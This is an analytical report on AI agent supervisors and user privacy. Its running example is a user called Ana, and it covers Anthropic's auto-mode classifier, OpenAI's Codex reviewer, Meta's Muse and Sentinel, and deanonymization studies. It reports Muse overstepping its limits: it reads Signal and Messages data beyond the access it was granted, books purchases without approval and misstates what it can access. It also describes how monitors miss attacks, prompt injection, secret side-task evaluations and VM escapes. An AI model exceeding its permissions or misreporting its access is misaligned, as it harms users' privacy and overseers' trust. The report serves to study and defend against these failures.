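The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. Claude Sonnet 5 is now the default, according to Anthropic's documentation, and may do better.

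In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier already had the user's message, so giving it more files wouldn't obviously have helped.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is supposed to look for a safer way and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. A false alarm usually means one retry, so a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is tolerable on long jobs.

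In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. One Claude app, Cowork, handles files, calendars and email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). The published error rates are all from Claude Code and may not carry over to Cowork. A command to delete a folder leaves little room for persuasion, but an email is mostly prose that the agent wrote, so a classifier that reads the outgoing message is again reading text that a hijacked agent could have written to persuade it.

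### Which of Ana's errors get through

Suppose Ana writes, "Send my October payslip to Marta Keller, my tax adviser." A reviewer like Chrome's gets this request and, let's say, the type of action, the recipient's address, and the number and format of the attachments. A reviewer like Claude Code's gets the request, the address, the text of the email and the attachment's file name. Neither opens the attachment or sees the search that turned up the address. They would probably do about as well as this:

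| Error | Reviewer like Chrome's | Reviewer like Claude Code's |
|---|---|---|
| The email goes to a friend called Marta | Passes, unless the address contains her surname | The same |
| The assistant attaches a doctor's letter | Passes | Passes if the file is called scan_0412.pdf |
| The assistant attaches September's payslip | Passes | Passes, unless the file name gives the month |
| Hidden text adds a second recipient | Probably caught | Probably caught |
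| The assistant sends an email nobody asked for | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| Hidden text makes the assistant leave a deadline out of its summary | Passes, because there is no action to check | Passes, because it doesn't see the agent's prose |

Both reviewers do better than one that sees only metadata, as in Ana's earlier example, because they also see her request. They can catch a second recipient or an unwanted email without reading any of her mail. They are worst at catching honest mistakes, such as picking the wrong PDF, because the assistant is still doing almost exactly what Ana asked. Attacks are easier to catch because they usually require an action that her request doesn't explain.

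Anthropic describes the same problem in coding. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injections.

*The Agent Knew* (2026), a paper on forecasting unauthorized actions, proves a limit of this kind. Take two situations, x⁻ and x⁺, that differ in one decisive fact, so that an action is acceptable in one and a violation in the other. Until that fact appears, everything the monitor M receives has the same probability distribution in both. M raises an alarm (M = 1) on the basis of what it receives, so

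Pr[M = 1 | x⁻] = Pr[M = 1 | x⁺].

The paper proves that if the agent hasn't come across the fact yet, a monitor can do no better than chance at telling the two apart, even when it sees the agent's whole context and internal activations.

The same argument applies much more often to a monitor with a narrow view. If the doctor's letter and the payslip produce the same record, a reviewer that stops 30% of the emails with the letter must also stop 30% of those with the payslip, however capable its model is.

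### The case for letting the supervisor read everything

A reviewer that doesn't read content misses ordinary errors, and some are serious. For example, the assistant might send Ana's medical letter to her landlord. Even a reviewer that is hard to trick can't reliably stop this without opening the letter. The assistant has already opened it, so letting the reviewer read it too may seem a small loss of privacy.

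There is also evidence that monitors catch more when they can read an agent's reasoning. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), produced with OpenAI, gave agents a software task and a secret side task, then had other models look for the side task in records of the agents' work. When these monitors could also read GPT-5's reasoning, their average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors got summaries of its reasoning instead of the full text. The test was small, and few of the agents made a clever effort to hide what they were doing. Still, Anthropic's reviewer gives up useful evidence by ignoring the agent's reasoning.

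OpenAI lets the reviewer of its coding agent, Codex, see more. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks when it lacks context, but rarely does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions invented for testing and 99.3% of injection attempts in three categories of attack. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these figures don't show that a reviewer works better when it sees more.

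They also found that attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, which is the danger that Google and Anthropic tried to avoid. A model that was hiding its intentions could also make a request that looked harmless, so Trębacz and colleagues want separate monitoring of the agent's reasoning too.

The injection test that Anthropic commissioned mostly measures how well the models resist attacks on their own, and it provides very little evidence about how much a reviewer should read. Claude models in auto mode did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer, which seems to favor the narrow view. But according to Anthropic, without these safeguards the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models' classifier therefore had almost nothing left to catch, while OpenAI's reviewer and the sandbox around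 its agent stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

In Anthropic's experiments with its own classifier, adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier do worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own framing more influence. Withholding the user's messages along with the agent's messages and tool outputs produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

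Later, Anthropic gave the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a set of attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research. A few relevant facts can therefore help a reviewer a good deal, although giving it everything the agent has read and said can hurt.

The classifier still doesn't receive some relevant facts. According to Anthropic's documentation, it treats a repository as private unless something it can see indicates otherwise. If the agent runs a command that shows the repository is public, the output doesn't reach the classifier in requests that Claude Code itself sends, so the user has to mention that the repository is public.

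### Asking Ana

The usual reply to the case for full access is that a narrow reviewer can ask the user when it is unsure. One advantage of asking is that Ana is allowed to see her own data. An app could show her the first page of the attachment next to the recipient's name without passing either to the reviewer. If she looked, she would recognize the doctor's letter at once.

However, the email with the doctor's letter gives the reviewer no reason to be unsure. It looks routine, so the reviewer is no more likely to ask about it than about the correct email. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask about whole categories of action. Chrome does this with a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and Parker says the agent will also try to pause before it sends a message or completes a purchase. Claude Code's users can write rules that always require a question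 before certain commands, though Anthropic warns that a rule doesn't match the same command written another way. Asking Ana about every email would catch more mistakes, but only until she got used to clicking "yes", as Anthropic's testers did.

*The Agent Knew* recommends a second channel that fetches the missing fact before the agent acts. For Ana, this could be a small program that opens the attachment and reports its type and month, choosing from fixed lists. It would have no other powers and would keep no copy. If an email that was supposed to contain a payslip had a medical letter attached, the reviewer would see the label "medical letter" and could veto the email. A hostile attachment might cause the program to choose the wrong label, but none of the attachment's text could reach the reviewer.

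Something still reads the payslip, but only briefly. The lists also need enough detail. If both of Ana's agreements are labelled "contract", her settlement agreement still goes to her landlord instead of the rental agreement.

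## Meta's Sentinel: a supervisor that controls what leaves the user's machine

A program that checks Ana's attachments is useful only if every email has to pass through it. Meta has built its personal agent, Muse, around such a checkpoint, called Sentinel.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and in Britain in November. Users message it in its own app or WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and buy things, and it keeps working while the app is closed. By November it had more than 10 million downloads, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Straits Times article that carries a Reuters investigation of Muse.

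Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares hardware with others but should have no access to them. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse. At launch, Meta promised that nothing Muse does would reach the internet unless Sentinel approved it.

### Two domains on one machine

Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack, so the virtual machine has two parts. Muse works in a compartment called the runtime cell, with the user's workspace and the tools it runs. Web pages and emails arrive there, along with any hostile text they contain. The credential store, Sentinel and the other security programs run outside the cell, where Muse shouldn't be able to change them.

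These machines run Linux, where an account called root has full control of the system. Root inside the cell counts as an ordinary user outside it, so an attacker who took over the whole cell still shouldn't control Sentinel. The cell also isn't allowed to reconfigure the network, which an attacker might try in order to find a way around Sentinel. It can't inspect the memory of programs outside it either, which might contain a real password.

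Two outsiders, the blogger Evan Hoffman and the analyst Tae Kim, got Muse to run commands and describe its machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*. A command to read the operating system's internal messages failed for lack of permission, as the design intends. Muse also offered Hoffman a remote login to its virtual machine. An attacker could try to set one up through an outgoing connection, the kind of traffic Sentinel is meant to check.

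When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) adds that Sentinel first looks for a policy that authorizes the action, and notifies the user if it finds none. Sentinel therefore checks an action against what the user has permitted, not against what the user wants done right now, as Chrome's critic does. If Ana has let Muse send email on her behalf, her permission also covers an email to the wrong Marta.

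### Stand-in credentials

When Ana connects her mail account, the access token goes into the credential store outside the cell. Muse gets a stand-in, a string that doesn't work anywhere else. To send an email, Muse writes a request that contains the stand-in. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes how Sentinel checks the request and swaps in the real token at the network boundary. If hidden text in an email causes Muse to reveal its token, the attacker gets only the stand-in.

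Passwords that a user types into Muse's browser go into the same kind of storage. For purchases, the payment service Link issues a card number that works once, so Muse never handles the real card. Meta's guide for British users says that Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in connected email, which an agent with control of an inbox could use to take over the user's other accounts. This protection is strong if a filter removes those messages before the model reads them, but if Meta has only told the model to ignore them, a prompt injection might override that instruction.

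The stand-in prevents theft of the token, but a hijacked Muse can still use the account. It can put the stand-in into a request to forward Ana's payslip to a stranger, and Sentinel will add the real token if her permissions cover that email. Preventing this kind of misuse therefore depends on what her permissions allow.

### What the supervisors have to read

To apply a rule such as "Muse may read email but not send it", Sentinel needs only the service and the type of request. But requests to a mail service normally travel encrypted, and no program can replace a token inside an encrypted request. Whatever makes the swap therefore has to handle the request before encryption, when the address, the message and the attachment are all readable. Ana's payslip passes through it in full, even if Sentinel checks only the address. Sentinel probably checks more, since Meta describes it as checking the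 information Muse sends out as well as its actions.

A second group of supervisors sits between Muse and its main language model. Sheasha describes a program called hatch-safety (Hatch is Meta's internal name for Muse) that runs separate models and classifiers. They check each request to the main model and each response for prompt injections and "frontier risk", which generally means severe harm that a very capable model could help cause.

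These models have nearly the full-content view. A language model can only work on text it receives, so its traffic includes Ana's instructions, every email Muse opens for her and every draft Muse writes. Like the classifier that scans web pages in Chrome, these models also read the hostile text and could be fooled by it.

The main model apparently runs on separate Meta servers. Muse told Hoffman and Kim this, and said that its own machine has two processor cores, 8 GB of memory and no graphics chips. An agent's account of its own hardware is weak evidence, but a machine that small couldn't run a leading model.

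Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of the virtual machine for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reports that software sends to its maker). The limit can't be very tight for inference. If Ana asks for a summary of her doctor's letter, the text has to reach Meta's model servers. Sentinel can stop the letter from going to her landlord, but if it kept the letter from Meta, Muse couldn't summarize it.

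### What Meta could read

Meta's policies forbid it to look inside users' virtual machines, but it technically could. David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired so, according to SiliconANGLE. Several of Muse's privacy promises depend on policy in this way, while others depend on how the software is built:

| Promise | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Muse can't see the user's passwords | The barrier between the cell and the credential store |
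| One user's Muse can't reach another user's data | The barrier between virtual machines |
| Meta doesn't look inside the virtual machine | Company policy |
| Meta doesn't train its models on interactions that contain emails or private messages | Company policy |
| Meta doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems | Company policy |

The barriers restrict Muse and other users, but not Meta, which runs the underlying computers. Meta can change its policy, and an employee can violate it.

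Users may miss that Meta's promise about training still lets it use their interactions to improve its models unless they turn this off. Meta first removes details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. It also leaves out interactions that contain private messages, but a program has to recognize those interactions to do so. If Ana types "my salary has gone up to €4,310, so what will I owe in tax?", the sentence contains no email and none of the listed details, so Meta might keep it. The advertising promise also has a gap, since shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the adverts a user sees, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*.

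### The Confidential VM

Encryption could replace Meta's policy against looking inside the user's virtual machine. At the launch, Meta promised a Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't open it.

The machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory while programs work on it, so that even the computer's owner can't read the data. In such systems, the chip usually signs a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, and the user's phone can check this statement before it releases the key. Without that check, the operator could load a version of the agent that copied everything out.

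Meta has built something similar before. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes using a trusted execution environment to summarize unread WhatsApp threads without letting Meta read them. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* reports that Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, for Muse. Meta has said it will publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but has given no date for either.

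Meta doesn't appear to have released the Confidential VM by early December 2026, and its November guide for British users doesn't mention it. So for now, a user who connects an inbox is relying on Meta's policy.

Encrypting the virtual machine won't be enough if the model runs on other servers, because Ana's letter would become readable there. The model has to run in a protected environment too. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* describes how Meta does this for a chat service, whose model runs inside hardware that Meta can't inspect.

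The same essay says that safety work relying on human review becomes harder, a drawback its author thinks is worth accepting. With Muse, Sentinel could still read Ana's outgoing mail inside the sealed machine, so it would see as much as before. But if it let her payslip go to the wrong Marta, no engineer at Meta could open the record to find out why. Meta would depend on Ana to report the mistake and share whatever details she was willing to. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for most users, though it might leave errors unfixed for longer.

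### Whose rules Sentinel enforces

Sentinel enforces the user's permissions, but Meta wrote the program and decides which permissions exist. The user and Meta can disagree about what Muse may do. Suppose Ana wants Muse to buy her groceries every week without asking. She can't permit that, because Meta requires approval for every purchase. Or suppose she has let Muse read her email but not send any, and it drafts a harmless reply. Meta's safety rules allow the reply, but it still shouldn't go out without her permission.

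These examples suggest that an action needs the user's permission and must also comply with Meta's rules. The safety models give Meta more control, because part of their job is to look for dangerous uses of the model, including any by the user. Ana presumably can't switch them off.

Meta can also update Sentinel, which gives the company more control over it than any setting does. Yet The Straits Times reports that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, so Ana is responsible if Sentinel wrongly lets an email through.

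Muse shows the user a full record of what it has done and plans to do, but Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security staff. If Ana connected her work email, her employer would have to look for traces in the mail service's logs. Some companies watch for OAuth grants, the approvals an employee gives when connecting an outside program to an account, but they would miss Muse if the employee pasted in an API key, a kind of password for programs, instead. The lack of a record for security staff protects Ana from a nosy employer, but it also makes the company less likely to notice a leak that affects its customers.

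### Approval fatigue

*Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026) reports that approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, set in within weeks among users of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic responded by setting a fixed boundary within which the agent could read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but had no network access. Prompts fell by 84%, which would turn 50 into 8. Fewer prompts should help, since Anthropic's testers were more alert early in a session. But even then they missed most of the dangerous commands, so a user who sees only eight prompts may still approve most of the dangerous ones.

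A coding agent can do much of its work with the network switched off, but a personal assistant needs the network because a large part of its job is sending things to other people. Meta therefore has to decide which outgoing actions require asking the user first. Its executives told Axios they were aware that users may approve requests reflexively, so Meta asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed once the user has authorized them. A permission can apply to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

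How well this works depends on how narrow the permission is. In Ana's case, Sentinel would probably respond like this:

| Ana's permission | Email goes to the wrong Marta | Hidden text adds a second recipient | Muse attaches the doctor's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every email | Asks; Ana may notice the address | Asks; Ana may notice the address | Asks; Ana notices only if she opens the file |
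| Muse may send email for me | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Muse may email Marta Keller at this address until Friday | Asks or blocks | Asks or blocks | Allows it |

If Ana has twelve payslips to send, the narrow permission saves her from answering a dozen questions, and it catches two of the three errors without relying on her to notice them. To catch the third, the permission would also have to specify the type of file, and Sentinel would have to look inside the attachment.

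Narrow permissions take more thought than pressing "yes", though, and people often grant access while setting up an app, when they want to get started and know very little about what the agent will do with that access. The broad permission in the second row is the easiest to give, and it lets through all the errors that the questions might have caught.

### Messages from phones and laptops

Muse's problems with private messages began with permissions of this kind. A Meta employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, although she hadn't knowingly given it access to other apps. Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society.

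When the testers asked for Signal messages, Muse bypassed the Connector tool, which users normally use to link an app, and relied on permissions from its initial setup. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse read messages the device had already decrypted, so it didn't break Signal's encryption.

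Meta called the cases Reuters described "isolated incidents" and said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Google likewise said Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. But a colleague of the employee had found that Muse had this access by default on Android. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, called the release of such agents "technologically reckless" and wants a standard way for developers to mark their apps as off limits to agents.

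Sentinel was the wrong tool for this problem because it controls what leaves a machine in Meta's cloud, and the Signal messages came in from the user's own devices. The assistant could see too much, and the sister had no say in what it saw.

Apple and Google control the permissions on those devices, so they can do more about this. On November 16 Apple introduced a test version of macOS that separates accessibility access from broader control of the computer. IBTimes UK reports that permissions granted earlier remain in effect, so people who have already set up Muse may need to withdraw them by hand.

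Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., made a similar complaint in September. Muse suggested that he write an article about something he had been discussing privately in Apple's Messages app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse said that its Mac app could read incoming notifications but that it had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that it was copying the Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He says he never gave it full disk access, which it should have needed to do this.

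IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that Meta disputes Aten's account. The Mac app can read Messages with the user's permission, so the disagreement is about whether Aten gave that permission. Nobody has publicly established how Muse gained access. If Aten is right, the Mac app accessed more than he allowed, and Sentinel was again not involved.

Aten's experience also casts doubt on Meta's advice, in its guide for British users, to ask Muse what it has access to. He did something close to that and got an answer that his own search contradicted. A list drawn from the actual permissions would be much more reliable than the model's description of them.

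### Attacks that go around Sentinel

Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in the Mac app on September 21. Malware already running on the user's Mac could change a hidden setting to make the app send its dictation traffic to the attacker. That traffic included the token the app uses to control Muse. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona.

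Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting. Singleton stressed that an attacker needed a foothold on the Mac first and couldn't use the flaw remotely. Wardle replied that a scammer could get that foothold by tricking someone into pasting in a command.

Columbus notes that the flaw didn't defeat the protections in the cloud. An attacker didn't need to defeat them, because Sentinel checks whether the user has permitted an action, and someone with the user's token appears to be the user. If approvals come through the same session, the attacker may also be able to give the approvals Sentinel requires. Confirming risky actions on a second device would help, for the same reason that confirmation of mass deletions should come through a channel the assistant can't use.

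Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that in late August Meta's engineers were dealing with a sudden rise in reported ways to break out of the virtual machines. At least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. Sentinel runs inside the virtual machine, so it can't stop somebody who escapes from the machine.

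Security teams worked nights and weekends to reduce what the agents could reach and restrict the network addresses that the computers running them could contact. A source at Meta told Koebler that the company had released "half-baked protections" to keep the launch on schedule, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. Engineers often find serious flaws just before a big launch, which is better than finding them afterward. Still, Meta takes the possibility of another escape of this kind seriously enough to offer $300,000 for a new one, its highest advertised reward.

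### Failures that Sentinel should have prevented

Some reports concern actions that Sentinel is meant to stop. One Meta employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another tester reported that it had signed up his dog for insurance at $888 a month instead of a $200 plan, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. Meta requires approval for every purchase, so if the Airbnb booking happened as described, Sentinel failed to stop a purchase it had the authority to block. Perhaps it didn't classify the final click as a purchase. Meta points out that its employees test different versions from the public one, so these failures may never have reached ordinary users.

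According to AI Central, which cites Reuters, tests around the launch also produced complaints that an agent had got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos, and that monitoring had switched itself off without explanation. Vishal Shah, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, answered that errors were inevitable but that the team had built every part of the system around safety, security and privacy.

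The photo incident looks like a failure of authority, because a guardrail existed but didn't work. The monitoring is harder to judge because it may have been a safety check, in which case the supervisor could no longer see what Muse was doing, or a task Muse was running for the user, such as watching a price.

The most alarming reports may not have involved a leak. During a chat about fishing weather, Muse told a Meta employee that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never told it about any bank account and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Muse offered to arrange a coffee table pickup for another employee, apparently based on a stranger's conversation. Meta attributed many of these messages to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, and said it had fixed the problem. Reuters couldn't determine whether the balances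 were real.

If Muse invented them, Sentinel had nothing to block, since a false message to the user doesn't violate any permission. If they were real, they must have crossed between accounts somewhere, possibly on servers that many users share. The fisherman's Sentinel still couldn't have stopped the leak, because it monitors what leaves his machine, and they would have leaked from somebody else's.

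Approval can also fail to protect the user when the request contains invented details. Employees reported that Muse had made up prices for products they then bought, which cost them money. A user who reads the request carefully and approves a $40 purchase still pays $50 more than they agreed to if the shop charges $90. Sentinel could prevent this by showing the user the price from the shop's checkout page instead of Muse's figure.

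## Experiments on what partial records reveal and what added agents leak

Giving a supervisor only metadata, or a copy with the names removed, protects the user only if such records reveal little private information. Researchers have tested this on phone logs and redacted writing, and they learned private details from both.

### What phone logs gave away

Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, collected logs of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts from the phones of 823 volunteers. The logs included the other party's number and the time, direction and length of each call or text, but no names or content.

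According to Akpan (2016), in *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata*, the researchers first used Facebook, Yelp and Google Places to match 32% of a random sample of phone numbers to names. A $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches raised that to 82%. The researchers also identified volunteers' romantic partners with 80% accuracy from the volume of calls and 76% accuracy from texts.

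The researchers then looked for more sensitive facts. One volunteer had a long call from a cardiology group, short calls with a laboratory and a drugstore, and a few calls to the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. They guessed that this person had a heart arrhythmia, and later confirmed it. Another volunteer spoke to her sister for a long time early one morning, called a Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and contacted it again over the following month.

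These are selected cases, so they show what a log can reveal but not how often such guesses are right. The logs also include information about people who never volunteered. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) reports an estimate that tracing one phone user's contacts, and then their contacts, would cover about 25,000 people.

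Email metadata may be easier to interpret than phone logs, because an address often names the organization, whereas someone has to look up a phone number. *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think* (Kqiku and Reinhardt, 2023) reports a user study in which friends and family called and texted each other more, while acquaintances and colleagues exchanged more email. A mailbox log might therefore reveal less about Ana's love life than her phone log would, but more about her dealings with doctors, lawyers and banks. If it showed an email from a fertility clinic, one to her sister an hour later, and one to her bank's loan department the next day, most people could guess that she was considering a loan for fertility treatment.

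A supervisor can often work without the revealing part of a record. The count rule for Summer Yue's inbox needs no addresses. To catch a misaddressed email, a small program could compare the address with Ana's contacts and report only "matches the person she named" or "doesn't match" to the supervisor. Deleting records quickly also helps. The heart patient's calls were revealing only in combination, so a one-day log reveals much less than a six-month log.

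### Finding people in redacted text

A redacted view hides names but keeps much of the surrounding detail, and language models are good at identifying people from such detail. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed the name, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), got 25 wrong, and made no guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

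People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous, and the summaries still named their institutions and people they knew. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

Their second test more closely resembles a supervisor reading redacted transcripts. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work, and then published them. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that it got 9 right and 2 wrong, and it refused or gave up on the other 22. They had no answer key, so these numbers are uncertain. An earlier attack on the same interviews had matched descriptions of projects to published papers. A redactor that looks for names, addresses and phone numbers wouldn't prevent this.

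The researchers also built a version for searching large collections in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facts about a person from the text.
2. A similarity search finds the closest candidates.
3. A stronger model compares them and picks one.
4. A confidence score decides whether to answer at all.

The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found the matching account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older method that compares lists of attributes found the match for 0.1%.

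More text makes a person easier to find. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the system tried to link two halves of the same user's activity. At 90% precision, it linked 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more films in both.

A stranger who found one redacted payslip would probably learn little about Ana, but a year of redacted transcripts might mention her profession, her town, her illness and a dispute with her landlord. Reusing labels makes this worse. If the tax adviser is PERSON 1 all year, everything about her is linked by that label. The redactor could use new labels for each task, and the supervisor would still be able to notice an email to the wrong Marta.

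Redaction also protects users less from the company that runs the supervisor, since the company usually knows whose account it is supervising. A transcript that says [USER] has a heart condition still reveals her condition to that company, so the redactor would have to remove the condition as well as her name. Hiding names helps more if the records later leak, or when the names belong to correspondents the company doesn't already know.

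### Counting what an agent collects

A supervisor may be able to fetch data as well as receive it, as OpenAI's reviewer for Codex can. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unnecessary private data agents collect when they can choose what to fetch.

The researchers gave ten agents 1,182 routine tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and education, with no attacker involved. For each task, they decided beforehand on a minimum scope, the information an agent needed to do the job. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory values from a patient's record. It can request those two fields or the whole record, which also contains the patient's national ID number and home address. If it requests the whole record, it fails the privacy test even if it never mentions the address.

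The main measure is the content exposure rate (CER):

CER = cases in which a tool gave the agent private data outside the minimum scope ÷ all cases

After each task, the researchers also turned off the agent's tools and asked it a question designed to bring out a private fact. Five of the ten agents did as follows:

| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Collected unneeded private data (CER) | Revealed a private fact when asked |
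|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because agents sometimes revealed a fact without any detected collection outside the scope.

Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more, although GPT-5.1 did comparatively well. Telling agents to collect less helped only partly, lowering the rate from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1. Half of the agents revealed private facts more often when the data contained confidentiality warnings. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what the tools can return.

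Every case offered the agent something it didn't need, so the rates probably overstate how often agents take more than they need in ordinary work. All ten models are also older than today's best. But the test measures the right thing for a supervisor, because a payslip in a supervisor's context or logs can leak later even if the supervisor's first report doesn't mention it.

To apply the same standard to a supervisor, someone has to define a minimum scope for supervising. Zhang and colleagues put information that is useful only for confirmation outside an assistant's scope, yet confirming things is a supervisor's whole job. By the assistant's scope, nearly everything a supervisor reads would be excessive. If its task is "make sure nothing went wrong", almost nothing would be. It makes more sense to set a scope for each check:

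| Check on Ana's email | What the supervisor needs | What would be excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Is it going to the right Marta? | Ana's request, the address, and the adviser's address in her contacts | The payslip |
| Is it the right document? | Ana's request and the attachment's type and month | Her pay, tax number and bank account |
| Did she ask for an email at all? | Her instruction and the proposed action | Other messages in her mailbox |

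A supervisor that opens Ana's payslip to check the month also collects her salary, much as the medical agent collects a home address along with two laboratory values. If a small program reported only "payslip, October", the supervisor could do the same check within its scope.

### What agents pass to each other

A supervisor can also receive too much because the assistant sends too much. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, studied what happens when one agent hands part of a job to another. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, of which the task required three. They ran the scenarios on five models, with one agent and then with two, and counted the runs in which at least one unneeded field got out:

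| Where the private data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | None to check | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None to check | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding the second agent reduced leaks in the final output but spread more private data inside the system. In 41.7% of all runs, an internal channel leaked private data but the final output did not. An auditor who read only final outputs would have missed about three in five of the runs with a leak. The gap was large even for the most careful model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked in 3.3% of outputs and 28.1% of messages to the other agent.

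The channel from an assistant to its supervisor is internal in the same way. The user doesn't normally see it, and a filter on outgoing email doesn't cover it. Suppose Ana's assistant opens twelve emails, including the letter from her doctor, while looking for her payslip. It sends her tax adviser only the payslip, but a full report to the supervisor contains all twelve emails. With the supervisor added, fewer of Ana's emails might go to the wrong person, but more of her private data might end up in logs.

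Those logs can contain things the assistant decided not to send. In a smaller test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put private data into its requests to outside tools in 74% of scenarios and into its logs in 85%, partly because the logs included its reasoning. A supervisor that reads an assistant's reasoning would see this data too.

The main experiment by El Yagoubi and colleagues is good evidence that internal messages need checking, but 68.8% isn't a reliable estimate for a supervisor's channel. They count any unneeded field in an internal message as a leak, even if no outsider reads it, and their second agent was a worker, not a supervisor. Their results also varied widely between tests. In trials with four popular agent frameworks, private data appeared in only 28% to 35% of internal messages. They attribute the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but messages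 there leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack. In another small set of scenarios, chosen to test defenses, final outputs leaked more often than internal channels.

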